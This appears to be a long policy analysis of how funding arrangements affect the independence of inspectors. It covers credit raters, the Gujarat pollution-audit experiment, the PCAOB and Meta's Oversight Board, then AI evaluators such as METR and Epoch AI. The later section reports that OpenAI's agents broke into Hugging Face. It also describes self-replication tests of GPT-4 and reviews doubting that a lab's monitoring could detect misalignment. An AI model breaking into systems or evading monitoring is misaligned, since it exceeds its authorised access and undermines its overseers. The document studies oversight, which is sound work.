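HEI faced a similar situation in its first years, which coincided with the Reagan administration's push for deregulation. Both funders kept paying, though HEI had finished so few studies by 1986 that they had little to object to. A third funder with different interests would be a more reliable safeguard than waiting. California, which has long sought stricter vehicle limits than the federal government, would be an obvious candidate. Without such a funder, HEI may have to wait for the EPA's position to change again. The present grant runs until August 2030, well into the next presidential term.

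## Who pays the checker: the US audit regulator and Meta's Oversight Board

The Health Effects Institute's sponsors cannot choose who studies car exhaust or who reviews the results. Most private inspectors work under the opposite arrangement, called issuer-pays, in which the firm they inspect hires them. Its defenders argue that inspectors will protect their reputations, since nobody values a certificate from an inspector known to lie. Evidence from credit ratings and from factories in India suggests that reputation often fails to keep inspectors honest. Two bodies have tried to separate the funding from the checking. The US audit regulator gets its money from a compulsory fee, and the board that reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram gets its money from a trust that Meta funds.

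### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay. Big rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's are for-profit firms, not hybrid nonprofit intermediaries, but US regulators gave their ratings an official role, for instance in rules on which bonds banks and insurers could hold. Until about 1970, investors paid for ratings by subscription. The agencies then began to charge bond issuers instead, partly because photocopiers let investors share ratings without paying.

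In the 2000s banks bundled home loans into securities and wanted AAA ratings for most of each bundle. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank that did not get AAA from one rating agency could go to another. Suppose an agency earns $500,000 for each deal it rates and refuses AAA to 20 deals out of 100. If those clients leave, it loses $10 million that year, and the other 80 have reason to wonder whether they will be next. The agency benefits from being strict only years later, if the securities it turned down default and people remember that it refused them AAA.

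Moody's eventually downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006, according to the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis. That does not prove bias, because almost everyone misjudged house prices. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that offer stronger evidence. Griffin and Tang compared two teams inside one agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more commercially minded team that issued them, and the gap between the two predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Neither study could assign agencies to companies at random,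 so something else about those companies might explain part of the difference.

### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and three other economists used random assignment to study a different audit market. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires its own auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and sample the wastewater and chimney gases. The plants in the study that reported a price paid about 24,000 rupees on average. The team estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

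The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010 the team and the state's pollution regulator put 233 of them, chosen at random, under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the readings showed.
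3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeats. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees a plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants still under the old rules, so the team could check reports against repeat measurements in both groups.

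| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | about 6% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | about 0.09 |

A standard deviation here measures how widely the engineers' readings varied. For one measure of water pollution, with a legal limit of 30 milligrams a litre, 0.30 standard deviations is about 60 milligrams a litre, twice the limit. Under the old rules, suspiciously many reports fell just below the limit, presumably because a result slightly under it drew less attention than a spotless one.

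Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the new system did more than attract honest auditors.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, they emitted 0.21 standard deviations less than the others. Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's enforcement explains this pattern, because it gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from truthful reports. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in less than 10 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than half.

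The estimate of lower emissions is less certain than the finding on false reports. It rests partly on a few control plants with very high readings, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues defend the high readings on the grounds that those plants had a record of heavy pollution. They tentatively estimate that the reform costs about $1,300 a plant and brings benefits of $7,300.

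The experiment could not show which part of the package mattered most, because all the treated plants got all of it. Some evidence suggests that paying auditors for accuracy helped by itself, since the pollution levels they reported jumped when that pay began. Random assignment without surprise checks might have achieved little, because a plant can bribe an auditor it did not choose. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the engineers doing the checks might eventually have colluded with the auditors.

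A more important limit for nonprofit checkers is that the researchers raised the money in the central pool. The plants paid no levy, so they had no reason to lobby against one. The experiment shows what happens when an inspector no longer depends on the plant, but not whether a pool that the inspected industry has to fund can survive politically. The US audit regulator has relied on such a pool since 2002.

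### A regulator above an issuer-pays market

Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron collapsed in late 2001 after years of hiding debts, and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in 2002 after an even larger accounting fraud. That July, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended the accounting profession's self-regulation.

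The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which describes itself as a nonprofit corporation established by Congress (PCAOB, 2025). It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects a sample of audits and can fine or ban offenders.

Listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, testified in favour of making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Of the measures in the Gujarat experiment, the United States adopted the surprise checks but not the random assignment of auditors or their payment from a central pool, and its pooled money pays only for the checks.

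### How the fee works

The PCAOB's money comes mainly from an "accounting support fee" on listed companies and on broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers. The 2026 fee was $306 million, with listed companies owing $280.3 million and broker-dealers $25.7 million (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*).

The PCAOB's rules divide the companies' part by market value:

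company's fee = total for all companies × (company's market value ÷ market value of all companies that pay)

Companies worth less than $75 million pay nothing, and investment funds count at a tenth of their value. If the paying companies are worth a total of $70 trillion, the rate for 2026 is about $4 for each $1 million of value. At that rate, a company worth $3.5 trillion would pay about $14 million, and one worth $700 million would pay about $2,800.

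The PCAOB does not depend much on any one payer. Even a company with 8 per cent of the total market value would supply only about $22 million, or 7 per cent of the whole fee. The company could not easily withhold its share, because the rules generally forbid an auditor to sign a clean report for a company whose fee is overdue. The fee also comes out of shareholders' money, and the audits protect shareholders.

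The firms that the PCAOB inspects pay it only small registration and annual fees, so a firm with a bad inspection report cannot threaten the inspectors' budget. Clients who prefer a lenient auditor cannot pay the PCAOB less either. This arrangement avoids the conflict of interest that damaged credit ratings, at least for the PCAOB itself.

### The SEC's hold on the budget

The PCAOB cannot set the size of the fee alone. The SEC must approve its budget every year, and the PCAOB may spend only within the approved budget. SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026) describes how this went for 2026:

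1. In March 2025 the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its programmes and plans.
2. The SEC replied with guidance on the budget.
3. The PCAOB submitted a draft, and the SEC's staff went through it.
4. On 26 November the SEC sent back a "passback" letter with its response.
5. On 19 December the PCAOB's board voted on the budget.
6. On 22 January 2026 the SEC approved it.

The SEC tells the PCAOB's board what to expect twice before the board votes in public. It must also approve auditing standards before they take effect, and it can review penalties the PCAOB imposes on firms.

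The White House has less control over the PCAOB. Its budget office decided that the automatic spending cuts in a 2011 law apply to the PCAOB, although Congress does not appropriate the PCAOB's money. The PCAOB therefore had to set aside 5.7 per cent of its 2026 budget, or $20.6 million, until the following year. The delay does little damage, but it shows that the government can still restrict money raised through a compulsory fee on private companies.

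SEC chairman Paul Atkins regards control of the PCAOB's budget as an essential safeguard. In a statement quoted in King & Spalding's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget* (2026), he called the SEC's oversight "a crucial check on the considerable authority" that the PCAOB has over audit firms, and likened the PCAOB's fee to a tax on public companies. The comparison is fair, and most people would want somebody to control a body that can levy a tax. But control of the budget also lets the SEC cut the PCAOB's funding if it thinks the PCAOB inspects too much.

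### The power to dismiss the board

The SEC appoints the PCAOB's five members for staggered five-year terms. Only two may be accountants, and an accountant may serve as chair only after at least five years out of practice. Congress originally allowed the SEC to dismiss a member only for good cause, such as abuse of authority.

After the PCAOB criticised a small Nevada accounting firm, the firm and an advocacy group challenged this design. In 2010, in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, the Supreme Court ruled for them on this point by five votes to four. The justices assumed that the president could dismiss SEC commissioners only for cause. The majority reasoned that because PCAOB members were also protected from dismissal, the president could not hold anyone properly responsible for the PCAOB. The Court struck out the members' protection and left the rest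 of the act standing. Since then the SEC has been able to dismiss a member at any time for any reason.

The SEC has used its freedom to remove members without giving a reason, together with expiring terms, to remake the board after changes of administration. It replaced all five members at the end of 2017 and dismissed the chair in June 2021. In July 2025 Atkins pushed out that chair's successor, Erica Williams, according to *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift* (Ho, 2026). Removing a PCAOB member takes only a majority of the SEC's commissioners, while ICANN's community, which can also remove directors without giving a reason, needs broad agreement among several groups.

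### The leak to KPMG

The fee and appointment rules did not address the risk that PCAOB staff would leak inspection plans to the firms being inspected. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, had been doing badly in inspections. In 2015 it hired a PCAOB inspections official, who brought confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. Another PCAOB employee, who was looking for a job at KPMG, helped pass on later lists. In 2016 KPMG partners had staff review some of the listed audits again before the inspectors arrived.

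The scheme defeated the purpose of sampling. In Gujarat, the auditors knew that somebody would repeat a fifth of their readings, but not which ones, so they had to be careful with all of them. If a firm performs 1,000 audits and knows which 50 inspectors will check, it can perfect those and neglect the other 950. The inspection report will then look excellent without reflecting the quality of the firm's other audits.

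The leak came to light in 2017 after a KPMG partner raised concerns. Prosecutors charged six people the next year, and in 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million to settle the leak case and a separate one about cheating on training exams. Some of the inspectors hoped to work at KPMG later, though they did not depend on it for their salaries. An audit regulator has to recruit people who understand audits, and the big accounting firms employ most of them.

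### The attempt to abolish the PCAOB

In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to close the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC within a year. The House Financial Services Committee approved the plan on 30 April as part of a budget bill, and the House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214, according to TXCPA's *Saved by the Byrd Rule* (2025). The plan would also have ended the accounting support fee. Dozens of former regulators and academics wrote to senators to object (Ho, *Former Regulators, Academics Say Provision to Eliminate PCAOB Violates Byrd Rule*, 2025).

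They argued that the plan broke the Byrd rule, which keeps provisions that are mainly about policy out of budget bills of this type. Such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. On 19 June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, agreed. The plan would therefore have needed 60 votes, which Flook (2025), in *PCAOB Elimination Plan Flies Into 'Byrd Rule' Wall in Senate*, judged almost certainly out of reach, and the Senate dropped it.

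The PCAOB came close to losing its whole income at once, even though it had thousands of payers and none of them stopped paying. Like the ten payments to the imaginary Body A at the start, its income all depended on one law. A Senate rule prevented the loss without any decision on whether the PCAOB was useful, and a future majority could try again in an ordinary bill.

### A smaller budget and a new board

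Atkins pushed Williams out the month after the parliamentarian's ruling, and the SEC began to reshape the PCAOB with the powers it already had.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | $350 million, awaiting SEC approval |
| Accounting support fee | $375.9 million | $306 million | not yet approved |
| Chair's pay | $672,676 | about $323,000 | |
| Other members' pay | $546,891 | about $317,000 | |
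| Staff at end of year | 864 | 817 expected | |

The PCAOB has approved a $350m budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). If the SEC also approves it, the budget will have fallen by an eighth in two years.

There was a reasonable case for some of this. The chair earned far more than the US president, whose salary is $400,000. The budget had grown by about 40 per cent between 2022 and 2025, and board member Christina Ho complained that the PCAOB had spent on average 7 per cent less than its budget since 2018. Kara Stein, another member, replied that the act deliberately allows pay comparable to the private sector because the work is complex. The pay cut for members saves just over $1 million a year, so its main effect is on who will accept the job.

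In January 2026 the SEC named Demetrios Logothetis, who had retired in 2019 after 40 years at the accounting firm EY, as chair. It also appointed three members: an official of the White House budget office, the chairman of the credit union regulator and a lawyer on the PCAOB's staff. Stein and Anthony Thompson left before their terms ended, while George Botic, previously the acting chair, stayed on as a member. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* points out that the board has changed with new administrations before.

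The new board has moved towards lighter regulation. In June it proposed to rescind some of the quality-control rules adopted in 2024, including one that required the largest auditors to hire an outside expert to evaluate their controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026) in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030 directs enforcement towards misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. Under a strict reading of that priority, much bad auditing would go unpursued, because an auditor who skips essential checks on a sound company causes no such damage.

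These decisions favour the firms the PCAOB oversees, but they are weak evidence of capture in the narrow sense. Voters elected a president who favours deregulation, the president chose the head of the SEC, and the SEC chose the board. An inspectorate that ignored an election entirely would be accountable to nobody. The proposal on outside experts looks closest to capture, because it relieves only the largest firms. Whether it harms investors depends on how many faults those experts would have found.

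Outsiders will struggle to measure the effect because they rely on the inspectors' own figures, whereas the researchers in Gujarat could measure the pollution themselves. The PCAOB's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. If the rate keeps falling, it could equally mean that audits have improved or that inspectors have become more lenient. The act also keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes them within a year.

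### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tried to create an independent check on itself without a law. Its Oversight Board reviews Meta's decisions to remove or keep particular posts and advises the company on its rules. The members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians from around the world. They began work in 2020, after criticism that Mark Zuckerberg and a few employees were deciding what billions of people could say.

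Meta put a trust between itself and the people who judge it, which works as follows:

1. Meta gives money to the trust, which began with $130 million to cover six years.
2. The trust owns a company that runs the Board and holds the members' contracts.
3. Individual trustees manage the company. The six who signed the 2025 version of the agreement include a former chair of ICANN's board.
4. The trustees must consent before anyone ends a member's contract. The Board's charter allows them to remove a member for breaking its code of conduct, but not for a ruling.

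Oversight Board members are better protected from dismissal than PCAOB members, because no official at Meta can dismiss them for an unwelcome decision, whereas the SEC can dismiss a PCAOB member for any reason. The trust agreement is also irrevocable, so Meta cannot take back what it has given (Oversight Board, 2025). Meta may swap the trust's assets for others, a power connected with the trust's tax status, but the trustees decide whether the replacements are of equal value.

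The trustees cannot amend the trust agreement without Meta's consent, and changes to the charter need Meta's consent as well as majorities of both the trustees and the Board's members. These requirements prevent the Board from widening its powers, or Meta from narrowing them, without the other's agreement.

### An irrevocable trust that runs out

Under the same agreement, nobody has to add money to the trust, except as its liability clause provides. "Irrevocable" therefore applies only to money already paid in. The Board has periodically needed more money since then, and each time Meta has decided whether to provide it and how much.

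In 2024 Meta promised the Oversight Board at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Reuters' *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* (2026). In May 2026 the Board announced a "top-up" that would keep it running through 2028 in *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, where its co-chair, Carozza, thanked Meta for its leadership. The announcement gave no amount, but MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028*, citing Reuters, put it at $13 million, less than half of the yearly minimum promised in 2024.

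Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that Meta had cut the Board's money significantly in 2026, had signalled more cuts for the next two years and might stop paying after 2028. They also said that staff expected layoffs and that Meta was referring fewer cases to the Board. The sources are anonymous, but their account is compatible with the public announcement, since Meta could keep its promise to pay until 2028 while paying less each year and nothing afterwards.

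Platformer attributed the cuts to Meta's spending on AI and its shift to automated moderation. Meta may not have meant the cuts as punishment, but they affect the Board in much the same way, because a body that expects its only funder to reconsider its funding in two years has a reason to soften its criticism.

Meta could have prevented this by giving the Board an endowment. At a return of 4 per cent a year, $750 million would yield $30 million a year indefinitely. The endowment would have cost Meta less than two days' revenue, based on its 2025 total of about $200 billion. But Meta would then have lost its last means of influencing the Board, whose members it could not dismiss. Shareholders might reasonably have asked what would happen if the Board stopped doing useful work.

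The trustees could reduce the Board's dependence on Meta by setting up a body that serves other companies, since the trust's purpose now covers content decisions on "one or more online platforms", not only Meta's. According to Platformer, a break with Meta along these lines was among the options under discussion. It would work only if other companies were willing to pay a body that may criticize them.

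### How often Meta follows the Board

The charter binds Meta to the Board's rulings on individual posts unless following them would break the law, and Meta has generally complied. The trust agreement is softer, with Meta and any other funder committing that they "intend to follow" these rulings. Compliance is a small burden because the Board decides only a few dozen of the hundreds of thousands of cases that users appeal each year.

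The Board's policy recommendations matter more, and Meta is free to reject them. From 2020 to 2025 the Board made more than 300, and Meta implemented about 75 per cent, according to MediaPost. This rate gives the same weight to a clearer notice to users as to a change in how Meta handles heads of government. The Board may also prefer to recommend what it expects Meta to accept, which would raise the rate.

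Two episodes show the limits of the Board's influence over Meta. In 2023 the Board overruled Meta's decision to leave up a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened opponents with violence. Meta removed the video, as the ruling required, but rejected the Board's recommendation to suspend Hun Sen's accounts for at least six months. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech without consulting the Board. Three months later, the Board criticised the announcement as hasty.

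The Board also relies on Meta for information. In 2021 it complained that Meta had not been fully forthcoming about a programme that gave prominent users special treatment. The Board had learned about the programme properly only after a newspaper published leaked documents. Unlike PCAOB inspectors, who can demand an auditor's working papers and penalise a refusal, the Board can only ask Meta for information.

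### What compulsory fees protect against

| Threat | PCAOB | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| A payer stops paying after an unwelcome finding | protected by law | exposed once the trust runs low |
| An overseer cuts the budget | exposed to the SEC each year | no public overseer |
| Somebody dismisses members over their decisions | exposed to the SEC | protected by the trustees |
| Lawmakers end the arrangement | exposed to Congress | largely protected |
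| Staff hope for jobs with those they check | exposed | exposed, if less directly |

A compulsory fee prevents companies from withdrawing their funding, but it leaves the regulator dependent on the government that sets the fee. It can even increase political pressure on the regulator's budget, because thousands of companies would like to pay less. They can complain to Congress or the SEC about the cost without threatening the regulator, and a sympathetic chairman can justify the resulting cut as sound management. Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund to pay for evaluations of AI systems, and a public body would likewise approve its budget and fees.

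Congress could weaken the SEC's control over the PCAOB by fixing the fee rate in law, for instance at the present level of about $4 per $1 million of market value. The SEC could then no longer reward or punish inspectors through the yearly budget. But the PCAOB's income would rise and fall with the stock market. A 20 per cent fall in share prices would cost it about $56 million, possibly just as the frauds of the boom years came to light, though a reserve could cover the shortfall. Approving budgets for several years at a time would be simpler and would leave the SEC in control of the total.

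The Supreme Court's ruling makes the audit regulator's board members harder to protect. Congress cannot simply restore the old rule against dismissal without cause, but it could make the SEC publish its reasons whenever it removes a member early. Meta's trust protects Oversight Board members because a private company can give up its power to dismiss people, while the American constitution often prevents a government agency from doing so. A checker with compulsory fees and trustees like Meta's would be harder to influence than either body is now. It would also need somebody outside the industry with the power to correct it.

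## AI evaluators and industry forums: METR, Epoch AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the government institutes

Like Meta's Oversight Board, most organisations that check advanced AI systems can ask for information but cannot demand it. The companies that build these systems, or labs, decide which outsiders may test a model before its release, which records they may see and often what they may publish. Some evaluators refuse the labs' money, so the labs influence them mainly by controlling access.

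### What evaluators need from a lab

An AI evaluation measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. To test for a dangerous ability, evaluators might give the model a computer and a task, such as breaking into a server, and record how often it succeeds. A failure may only mean that the testers handled the model badly, so they also try better tools and instructions and, where the lab allows it, fine-tuning (extra training on a particular kind of task).

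Some of this research needs little help from a lab. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has measured the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. That length doubled about every seven months for six years, according to METR's *Why donate?*. METR could do most of this work with models that anyone can pay to use.

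To judge whether a lab has its own internal AI agents under control, evaluators need access to unreleased models, records of what the agents did and details of the lab's safeguards. Only the lab has these, so evaluators depend on it even if they never take its money.

### Six bodies and their money

METR relies on donations. Its listed supporters include TED's Audacious Project, the Packard Foundation, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. A contract with the EU's AI Office provides a small part of its income. METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations that employees of the leading labs make or direct, but it accepts free use of the labs' models.

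METR has no pressing shortage of money. In August 2026 it announced in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If each of its roughly 35 employees cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the commitments would cover about four years, before computing costs. But METR's list of donors gives no amounts, so outsiders cannot work out its effective number of payers.

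Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that tracks the computing power, cost and performance of AI. It depends on both donations and paid work, and some of that work is for labs whose models it measures.

Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Its member companies, charities, universities and news organisations work together on voluntary guidance, for instance on labelling AI-made images. It takes company money as unearmarked gifts, so a member cannot pay for a particular report or conclusion. But a company can still leave, and the guidance achieves little unless companies adopt it. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not seen the Partnership change how its corporate members behaved.

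The Frontier Model Forum is the labs' own association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, Amazon and Meta joined the next year, and the members fund it. It publishes advice on testing models and runs an agreement under which members share information about threats and weaknesses. This channel is valuable because rivals that do not trust one another directly may still use it. But the Forum is not a check on its members, because its effective number of payers is at most six, and all six have the same interest in how governments regulate them.

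The Forum also shows how a pooled fund can become less independent of its funders. In October 2023 the Forum's members and several philanthropists set up a fund of more than $10 million for AI safety research, administered by an outside nonprofit, the Meridian Institute. When Meridian closed in 2025, the Forum took over the fund's administration.

Taxpayers fund the British and American government institutes, so no lab can cut their budgets. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. The American institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the standards agency NIST. Congress allowed CAISI's predecessor up to $10 million for 2024, a seventh of what METR raised in six months of 2026.

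Ministers can still change what the institutes do. In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute and removed bias and free speech from its remit. On the same day it signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services, so the government that funds the institute also wants help from a company the institute evaluates. In June 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the American institute and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Both institutes have also relied on voluntary agreements with labs for early access to models.

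| Body | Main source of money | What it needs from the labs |
|---|---|---|
| METR | donations | unreleased models, records, free tokens |
| Epoch AI | donations and paid work | some customers, some model access |
| Partnership on AI | gifts from companies and foundations | members who adopt its guidance |
| Frontier Model Forum | the labs | money, staff time, information |
| AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | early access to models |
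| CAISI | US taxpayers | early access to models |

### GPT-4 under a confidentiality agreement

In early 2023 METR was still ARC Evals, a project of another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center. OpenAI gave the team access to GPT-4 before its release. The team tested whether the model could copy itself to new computers, obtain money and keep running without human help. It connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code and assign work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as preparing a phishing attack and installing a language model on a new server. The team found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own.

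OpenAI described this work in the safety document it published with GPT-4, and many people concluded that METR had audited the model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, a 2024 post, rejected that description. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the lab what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect OpenAI's decision to release the model.

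The access was also inadequate. OpenAI acknowledged in its document that the team could not fine-tune GPT-4 and had not seen the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. Both improvements could have helped a model survive on its own. The team's negative result therefore applied to a weaker system than the one OpenAI released. A positive result would have been more informative, since the stronger version could presumably do whatever the weaker one could.

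The confidentiality terms also created a bias. If ten labs commission private tests, and the three with alarming results keep them secret while the other seven publish, the public sees no alarming results even though every evaluator was honest. OpenAI published the limits of the test, so it hid less than its contract allowed. But METR could not have corrected a more favorable account without OpenAI's consent.

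### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. The problems had to be new and secret, because a model trained on the solutions can score well without being good at mathematics. When Epoch AI introduced the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved less than 2 per cent of it. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper.

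Most contributors had not known of OpenAI's support. After a post on the forum LessWrong complained about this in January 2025, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the organisation had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of o3. Epoch AI then explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see most of the solutions. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them.

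There is no evidence that OpenAI broke that agreement. Epoch AI kept the solutions to 50 problems from OpenAI, which allows a check: a model that had learned the other solutions should do noticeably worse on those 50. The check is fairly weak, however. If a model's true success rate is 25 per cent on both sets, the standard error of the gap between its scores is

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) = 0.067

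A gap of up to 13 percentage points could then arise by chance. The comparison would reveal a model that had memorised the answers, but probably not one that had gained a few points from knowing what sort of problem to expect.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and the model solved about 10 per cent of the problems, a much lower figure than OpenAI's. Epoch AI offered innocent explanations for the difference, including that OpenAI had probably used more computing power and a different set of problems. Epoch AI published the lower figure even though OpenAI funded it, which is good evidence that OpenAI's money did not control the results.

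Keeping OpenAI's funding secret caused the damage, because mathematicians could not decide whether they wanted to write problems for OpenAI, and readers could not take the connection into account when they saw the 25 per cent score. The Health Effects Institute has received half its core budget from car makers for decades with less trouble, partly because the funding is public knowledge. Epoch AI could have refused a contract that hid the funder, and Besiroglu said afterwards that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

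### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports that argue, with evidence, that its models currently pose little risk of catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them. For the first, in October 2025, it saw the unredacted drafts and obtained more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR (2025) judged that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance and agreed that the risk was very low.

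METR became more critical in 2026. In May, it reviewed what Anthropic had written about the risk of AI taking over AI research and found the company's conclusion inadequately supported (METR, 2026). Anthropic agreed to revise the public report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one. Readers could therefore compare METR's views before and after Anthropic responded, which few auditors allow.

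The October 2026 review concerned misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models had been low in July. But they attributed this mostly to the models not yet being capable enough, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

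Anthropic left some examples out of the public version of its report, and those examples led the reviewers to think that its monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report would have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, and had only the reviewers' word for how far to correct that view.

According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method, without altering any conclusion.

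The severity of the review is the best sign that the veto did not soften it. But METR still endorsed Anthropic's main conclusion, which an honest reviewer would do if the risk was low, and a cautious reviewer might do even if it was not. A review that contradicts the company on the main question would be a better test. Two weeks later, METR came closer to writing such a review.

### Evaluators inside the company

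On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and promised to let outside evaluators work permanently inside the company. They would have the same access as its own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). That week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning that labs were gambling with people's lives. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI made a similar promise in September, and companies pledged to work with independent evaluators in an agreement with the White House.

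In October Anthropic named METR, the biological-risk nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as its first evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for such evaluators, including that they "shouldn't hold equity in the company they're evaluating" or depend on it financially. Accenture is a less obvious fit than METR because it has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help large companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture hardly depends on the partnership, which is a tiny part of its business, but it has a commercial reason to want those customers to trust the models.

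According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace and equipment at Anthropic, which kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings. This is in tension with the September promise. One can defend both by distinguishing control over conclusions from control over confidential facts, since removing a trade secret from a report does not change the evaluator's judgement.

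METR's first assessment under the new terms, published on 5 November, shows how much the distinction leaves to the company. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, because details of why Anthropic's research is getting faster could help a competitor do the same, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because outsiders could use those details to check METR's conclusions.

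METR was protected against silent censorship because it could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the kinds of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation. This makes the loss more serious, because outside experts who might have interpreted the evidence differently never saw it.

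The companion review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

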